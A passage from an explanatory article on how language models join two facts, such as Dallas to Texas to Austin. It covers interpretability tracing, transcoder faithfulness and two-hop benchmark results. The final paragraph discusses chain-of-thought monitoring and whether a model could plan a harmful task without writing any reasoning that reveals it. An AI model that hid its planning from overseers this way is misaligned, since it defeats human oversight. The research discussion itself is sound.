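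Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a last layer for the intervention and calculate in advance what the MLP outputs up to that layer would be with the feature changed. They then hold the outputs at those values and let the model run normally after that layer.

The intervention method guarantees some of the results. If a Dallas feature is in layer 1, a Texas feature is in layer 3 and the intervention runs to layer 5, suppressing the Dallas feature will lower the input to the Texas feature by exactly the amount in the graph. In this case the experiment repeats the graph's arithmetic, with the same weights and fixed attention. Ameisen and colleagues say they get this effect "for free".

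The drop in Haiku's Texas features when the researchers suppressed the Dallas features may therefore be partly automatic, which would make it weaker evidence for the first hop than it looks. The steadiness of the "say a capital" features may also be less informative than it looks. If those features come before the last layer of the intervention, indirect effects could not have reached them.

Constrained patching doesn't guarantee effects further along a chain. If feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word, then suppressing A tests whether C and the word respond. Lindsey and colleagues rely most on the model's outputs, which are easy to interpret and aren't guaranteed by the procedure. When they suppressed Dallas, Haiku named other state capitals, though nothing in the procedure forced it to.

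The researchers had some freedom in how they looked for effects. They typically tried several choices for the last layer of an intervention and used the one with the largest effect. They often had to inject new features well above their usual activity, perhaps because the features capture only part of each mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse".

An answer that seems to make sense can also be a coincidence. With the features for the final digit 6 in 36 + 59 suppressed, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last place. If so, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have made it add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. Such a coincidence is much less plausible for the Texas swaps, where five different replacements each produced the matching capital.

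### How two steps can become one

Because a cross-layer feature can write to every later layer, it can also deliver the result of a later step early. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this on a tiny network whose weights the researchers set by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. The network computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

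where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, $e$ is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and $f$ is 0. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, both neurons are 0. So $e + f$ is 1 exactly when $a$ XOR $b$ is true, and $g + h$ does the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer combines them in one neuron:

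$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

When both XORs are true, the four values $e$ to $h$ sum to 2 and $i$ is 1. Otherwise they sum to at most 1 and $i$ is 0. These four values are the middle step, like Texas in the Dallas question.

The researchers trained a per-layer and a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. The per-layer version had second-layer features that read the middle values, as the real network does. With enough features and enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer version never activated a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated for one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the middle values and the final answer. The resulting circuit has paths from the inputs to the middle values and from the inputs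 to the answer, but none from the middle values to the answer. In the real network, however, cutting the link between the two layers destroys the answer.

The sparsity penalty encourages features to write to several layers. It depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, so writing equally strongly to $N$ layers multiplies that length by $\sqrt{N}$ instead of $N$. As an invented example, suppose a feature writing to one layer has a value of 1 inside the tanh, which gives a penalty of tanh(1) ≈ 0.76. Adding a similar feature in the next layer raises the total to 1.52, but letting the first feature write to both layers raises it only to tanh(√2) ≈ 0.89. A lookup table usually needs many more features than the step-by-step computation it replaces, which should discourage such shortcuts in large models, but the small added penalty for extra decoder vectors encourages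 them.

Commenters on the researchers' online write-up questioned how much this matters. One argued that a single layer can compute the function, so a one-layer transcoder for it could be faithful. Lange, a co-author, replied that the real circuit has two separate steps and that a transcoder is meant to show how the original model solved the task, not just to reproduce its outputs. Another commenter cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and wanted to see inputs on which the transcoder and the network disagree, such as numbers other than 1 and −1. Lange liked the proposed test but said that two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still be different. Lange's standard is the relevant one for the Dallas question, since recall and two-step reasoning both give "Austin".

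The evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the researchers' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Comparably trained per-layer transcoders did not show this imbalance. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contribution to the answer in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while in per-layer graphs it built up steadily.

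The two kinds of transcoder also produced different explanations of how Gemma completes a passage from the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which also responded to unrelated text. Suppressing them changed Gemma's output from "sell" to "selling". The researchers found no counterpart in the cross-layer graph, which looked like pure memorisation. A commenter objected that the transcoder might have missed a feature in this one case. The researchers replied that the sparsity penalty makes such misses systematic, though they were still working on more cases. They also accept that the cross-layer explanation may be right, since they don't know how Gemma actually completes the passage.

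Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a related problem. Their per-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another. The cross-layer graph showed none of this. If the original model does reinforce the features this way, they write, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful here. However, the per-layer transcoders had a worse replacement score on the sentence about examiner interviews, 0.37 compared with 0.61 for the cross-layer version.

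For the Dallas prompt, this bias would tend to obscure the Texas step rather than create a false one. A transcoder that collapsed the two hops would produce a graph with a direct edge from Dallas to Austin and little or no edge from Texas to Austin. The published graph has both edges, so any collapse was at most partial. The size of the shortcut is much less certain. In the earlier invented example, Dallas had a direct influence of 0.2 on Austin and an influence of 0.5 through Texas. A model that sent all 0.7 through Texas could produce the same graph if the transcoder moved 0.2 of it onto the direct edge. Tracing the Dallas prompt in Haiku again with per-layer transcoders would help show how much of the shortcut is in the model itself.

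### Whether Haiku normally uses Texas

The swap result may not show that Haiku goes through Texas on the original prompt. Haiku can presumably name the capital of California when asked directly, so it has some way of getting from California to Sacramento. Injecting California strongly enough might trigger that mechanism and override whatever the model was doing before, even if it had only been recalling that Dallas goes with Austin. In that case, the swap would show only that Haiku can take the second hop.

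The inhibition experiments partly address this concern because they change features that the prompt itself had activated and don't introduce a new place. With Dallas suppressed, Haiku still named state capitals, so the part of the computation that makes the answer a capital was already active. But suppressing Dallas can't distinguish the route through Texas from the shortcut. Pushing features to negative values also disturbs the model more than removing them would.

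Arora and colleagues suppressed Texas itself in Llama, but the evidence that Texas contributed to Haiku's answer is more indirect. Haiku's Texas features were active on the unaltered prompt and promoted "Austin" in the graph. The swap showed that Haiku's later layers respond to which state is represented. It would be surprising if those layers responded to injected California features but not to the Texas features already there, so Texas probably contributed to the original answer, though this evidence doesn't show how much.

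Researchers could measure how much the Texas features contribute to the answer "Austin" by setting them to exactly zero, leaving the Dallas features alone and recording how far the probability of "Austin" falls. Ameisen and colleagues warn that initially inactive parts of a model can compensate when researchers suppress a feature, so even this test might understate the role of Texas.

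## Checking from the outside whether a model can join two facts

Tracing explains one prompt at a time and requires access to a model's internals. Checking only the answers works on almost any model and can cover thousands of questions, but the tester has to rule out ways the model could answer correctly without joining the two facts.

### What a fair test has to control

The tester has to stop the model from writing a chain of thought, because a chain of thought would turn a two-hop question into two easy ones. The tester also has to ask about each fact separately, because a model that doesn't know who directed a film can't give the director's year of birth, even if it is good at joining facts.

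The Dallas prompt's weakness is that a model may have memorised the answer, and this is harder to rule out. In November 2024, researchers built a set of questions that left out any case where the first item and the answer might have appeared together in training. They also removed questions that a model could guess from common answers or from part of the wording. Without a chain of thought, the best models could join about 80% of the pairs of facts they knew when the bridge entity was a country, and about 5% when it was a year.

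Most developers don't publish their training data, so anyone who applies this filter has to use other large collections of text instead. Using invented facts avoids this problem.

### The two-hop curse

In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 triplets, each with a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The researchers fine-tuned existing models (trained them further) on these facts, with 30 paraphrases of each question and answer.

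For 450 of the triplets, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, both with and without a chain of thought. This encouraged the models to learn a general way of joining facts. For the other 243, the training data included only the two separate facts, and the researchers tested the models on the two-hop questions.

All four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) learned the separate facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the spouse's name first. Without a chain of thought, they scored at chance. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also measure the probability the model gave to the correct city, which was about the same as for a random city from the other test answers. This is stronger evidence than the wrong answers alone, because a model that had partly joined the facts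 would probably give the correct city some extra probability even when it named another one.

Two remedies failed. One forced the models to store the first-hop facts in earlier layers than the second-hop facts, so that they would come up in the right order. The other added a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{LM} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{LM}$ is the usual loss for predicting text, $\mathcal{L}_{aux}$ penalises the model for failing to represent the spouse partway through its computation, and $c$ sets the weight of the penalty. One version pushed the model towards a state that would produce "Hay" as output, and the other towards the embedding it uses when reading "Hay". The penalty fell to zero on the training questions but stayed high on new ones, so the models never learned a general way to find the spouse. The experiment therefore couldn't show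 whether doing so would have been enough to join the two facts.

Llama did answer some two-hop questions when the two facts always appeared in the same training document. It also answered some without any fine-tuning, when the prompt contained both facts mixed in with those of ten other triplets. Balesni and colleagues suggest that training on both facts in the same document makes "Russ" directly predictive of "Showing", so the model may answer without joining the facts. When the facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't have to retrieve them from its MLPs, and attention can reach both at once.

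The 2024 paper also tested nine leading models on real facts, counting only questions where the model could recall both facts. Without a chain of thought, the models got every question wrong in more than half of the categories. The paper concluded that language models lack a general ability to reason this way, and called the complete failure to join separately learned facts the "two-hop curse".

In September 2025, Balesni and colleagues published a revised version with a new title and narrower claims, mainly because of a new experiment in which only one of the two facts was invented. They taught Llama 3 8B facts linking fictional people to real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions such as who created Hassan-Virtanen's favourite language. The answer was something the model already knew from pretraining, its original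 training on a very large body of text.

Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions without a chain of thought. No document could have linked Nadia Hassan-Virtanen to the creator of Scala, so Llama must have joined the two facts in at least some cases. But it would have scored about 65%, more than three times as high, if it had used every real fact it knew.

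### Why the second hop fails

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in how a model represents the bridge entity. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce Hay as an output, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to use Hay as an input. To answer a two-hop question, the model must use the output of the first fact as the input to the second, but the two representations may not match. A chain of thought avoids this problem because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it back as input.

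This doesn't explain why an invented fact can be joined to a real one, since the model learned the invented fact as an output in that case too. Perhaps a real entity such as Scala has appeared in many facts, sometimes as the answer and sometimes as the subject, so the model has a single representation of it that works in both roles.

*Hopping Too Late* (2024) places more emphasis on timing. On prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", Biran and colleagues found that models identify John Lennon in the early layers and only then begin the second hop. By that point, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about Lennon's spouse. To test this, they copied the model's activity from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave it another pass through the layers in between. In the best case, this corrected more than half of the wrong answers. They tried many pairs of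 layers and counted an answer as corrected if any pair worked, so this is an upper estimate of how often timing was the problem.

Shi (2026) tested the explanation based on outputs and inputs more directly in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*. Shi fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on altered facts, such as a person's new citizenship, and asked two-hop questions, such as who is head of state of that person's country. The models recalled the new facts at least 97% of the time but answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions correctly. With their original knowledge, they had answered between 51% and 54% of such questions correctly.

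Shi then looked at the model's state at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name. In Qwen2.5, fine-tuning had barely moved this state towards the new country. Shi replaced it with the original model's state from reading the new country's name in a neutral sentence. Accuracy rose from between 21% and 28%, depending on the fine-tuning method, to about 55%, so the second hop still worked but fine-tuning had not given it the right input. Inserting the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

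Shi's remedy adds this target to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{read} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}$$

Here $h_t(d(s))$ is the model's state at layer $t$ at the end of the description, and $e_t(o)$ is the original model's state at that layer after reading "This is about Japan". A second term keeps the descriptions of other people unchanged. After this training, the three models answered 71%, 62% and 63% of the two-hop questions correctly, better than they had done with their own knowledge.

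When Shi kept everything else the same, accuracy was only 22–23% with the output form of the word as the target and 25–27% with the input embedding. These are essentially the two targets that Balesni and colleagues tried, which may be why their second remedy failed. The later layers seem to need the representation that the model builds partway through, after it has processed and identified the name.

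On the test with invented people and real things, Shi's method raised Llama 3 8B's score from 17% to 49%. The model scored 67% when the question named the real thing. But the method depends on the model already having a good representation of the bridge entity, so it doesn't show how to join two invented facts, where the bridge entity is new.

### What a model has to see in training

Experiments on models trained from scratch can control exactly which facts appear together. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on artificial facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some facts also appeared in two-hop questions. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had been used in other two-hop questions during training. With enough training, it could do this even if the first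 fact had only appeared alone. If the second fact had only appeared alone, the model kept failing however long it was trained.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation resembles the one in *Hopping Too Late*. When a model learns a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only turn that answer into a word. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity and the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which they haven't learned to do if that fact appeared in training only on its own. The researchers supported this explanation by training the upper layers separately on such facts, presented as internal states instead of words, which substantially improved accuracy. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once, also overcame the problem, because the layers that store the second fact run again after the bridge entity has been found.

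This fits the results for Llama well. The model learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala, and that fact probably appeared there in many contexts, so the model can combine it with a newly taught first fact. When both facts are new, the second has never been part of a longer question.

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit with facts written in ordinary English. They trained small GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models recalled single facts with up to 97% accuracy but almost never answered questions such as when a person's closest friend was born. The researchers then added two-hop text about some of the people to the pretraining data. The best mixture raised accuracy to 76% for those people, on questions held back from fine-tuning.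 For everyone else, accuracy stayed at chance in all nine formats they tried.

The form of the extra text mattered too. Accuracy stayed at 2% when the text always named the friend. It rose to 54% when the text left the friend out, as the test questions do, and to 71% when that text was written as structured data. None of this helped with three-hop questions. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a reusable way of joining facts. Their models had well under a billion parameters, so the result may not apply to systems trained on far more varied text.

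### Scores on newer models

The best models have improved a lot since 2024. A test from January 2026 used questions that link facts through numbers, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Few documents would mention such a pair of facts together, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Without a chain of thought, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on two-hop questions and 34% on three-hop ones, while the much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, better than its successor Opus 4.5. With four hops, every model was at or near chance.

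Gemini's scores came from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. This filler contains no information about the question, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute. Without it, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Users can't turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so the test counted an answer as wrong if the interface returned any reasoning with it. There is still a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the interface showing it.

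In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani compared two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 handwritten prompts, with at least 20 attempts at each. Astra was never worse than Sol. Four of the prompts had the same ending. Each led to a city whose airport bears an inventor's name. The model had to count the letters in that surname and answer with the element that has this atomic number. In the first, the prompt named the city, Belgrade. The others described it less and less directly, which added steps:

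| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| the last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| the last national capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| the same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

From an informal test, Subramani roughly estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops, including some through fairly rare facts, and Sol two or three. Astra may skip some steps, but its accuracy drops as the chain grows, which suggests that the added steps do make the question harder. Subramani describes Astra as a looped transformer and suspects that the loop gives it several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. That would agree with the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, but nobody has shown that looping caused the improvement.

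### When the facts are in the prompt

Models usually join facts much better when the prompt supplies them than when they must recall them. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on chains of real facts with reasoning turned off. In one condition, the models had to recall the facts from memory, and the test included only chains where the model knew every fact. In the other, the prompt stated the facts under invented names, among sixteen similar chains that led elsewhere. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered every two-hop question correctly from the prompt but only 37–64% from memory. With four facts to join, they answered at most 12% correctly from memory, while Kimi still answered 81% correctly from the prompt.

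Models can fail to join two facts even when both are in the prompt. When Detkov and colleagues gave the same three models a list of links among 50 to 60 randomly labelled points, the models could almost always name a direct neighbour of a given point, but they could name a point exactly two links away only 9–40% of the time.

The ability to join two facts may also depend on training after pretraining. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters that had only been pretrained, on about a trillion tokens or more. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, so guessing would score 33%. The largest transformers scored about 50%, but lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple reasoning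 examples early in pretraining.

A high score with facts in the prompt is therefore poor evidence about recall from memory, which is what the Dallas question tests.

### How this fits with the Dallas result

Haiku's use of Texas is compatible with the two-hop curse. Haiku learned both facts in pretraining, where Texas must have appeared many times as the answer to one question and the subject of another. The fine-tuned models had to join two newly learned facts through a bridge entity they knew little else about. If the training studies are right, the second fact matters most, and few second facts are as well practised as "the capital of Texas is Austin". The revised paper by Balesni and colleagues cites the Dallas circuit as a case where real two-hop reasoning occurs alongside a shortcut.

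The two kinds of evidence also complement each other. The swap to California gave evidence of a middle step, which answers alone could not do for such a familiar pair, but it can't show how often Haiku joins facts on less familiar questions. The answer-based tests suggest that success depends heavily on the model and the facts.

This matters for people who oversee AI systems by reading their chains of thought. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues argued that models that can't reason without writing out the steps would have to plan where people can read it. The newer scores weaken that hope. But trivia questions are an imperfect guide to dangerous planning, where the relevant facts may already be in the prompt or closely associated in the model's memory. A more direct test would be whether an AI agent can carry out a harmful task without writing any reasoning that reveals it.
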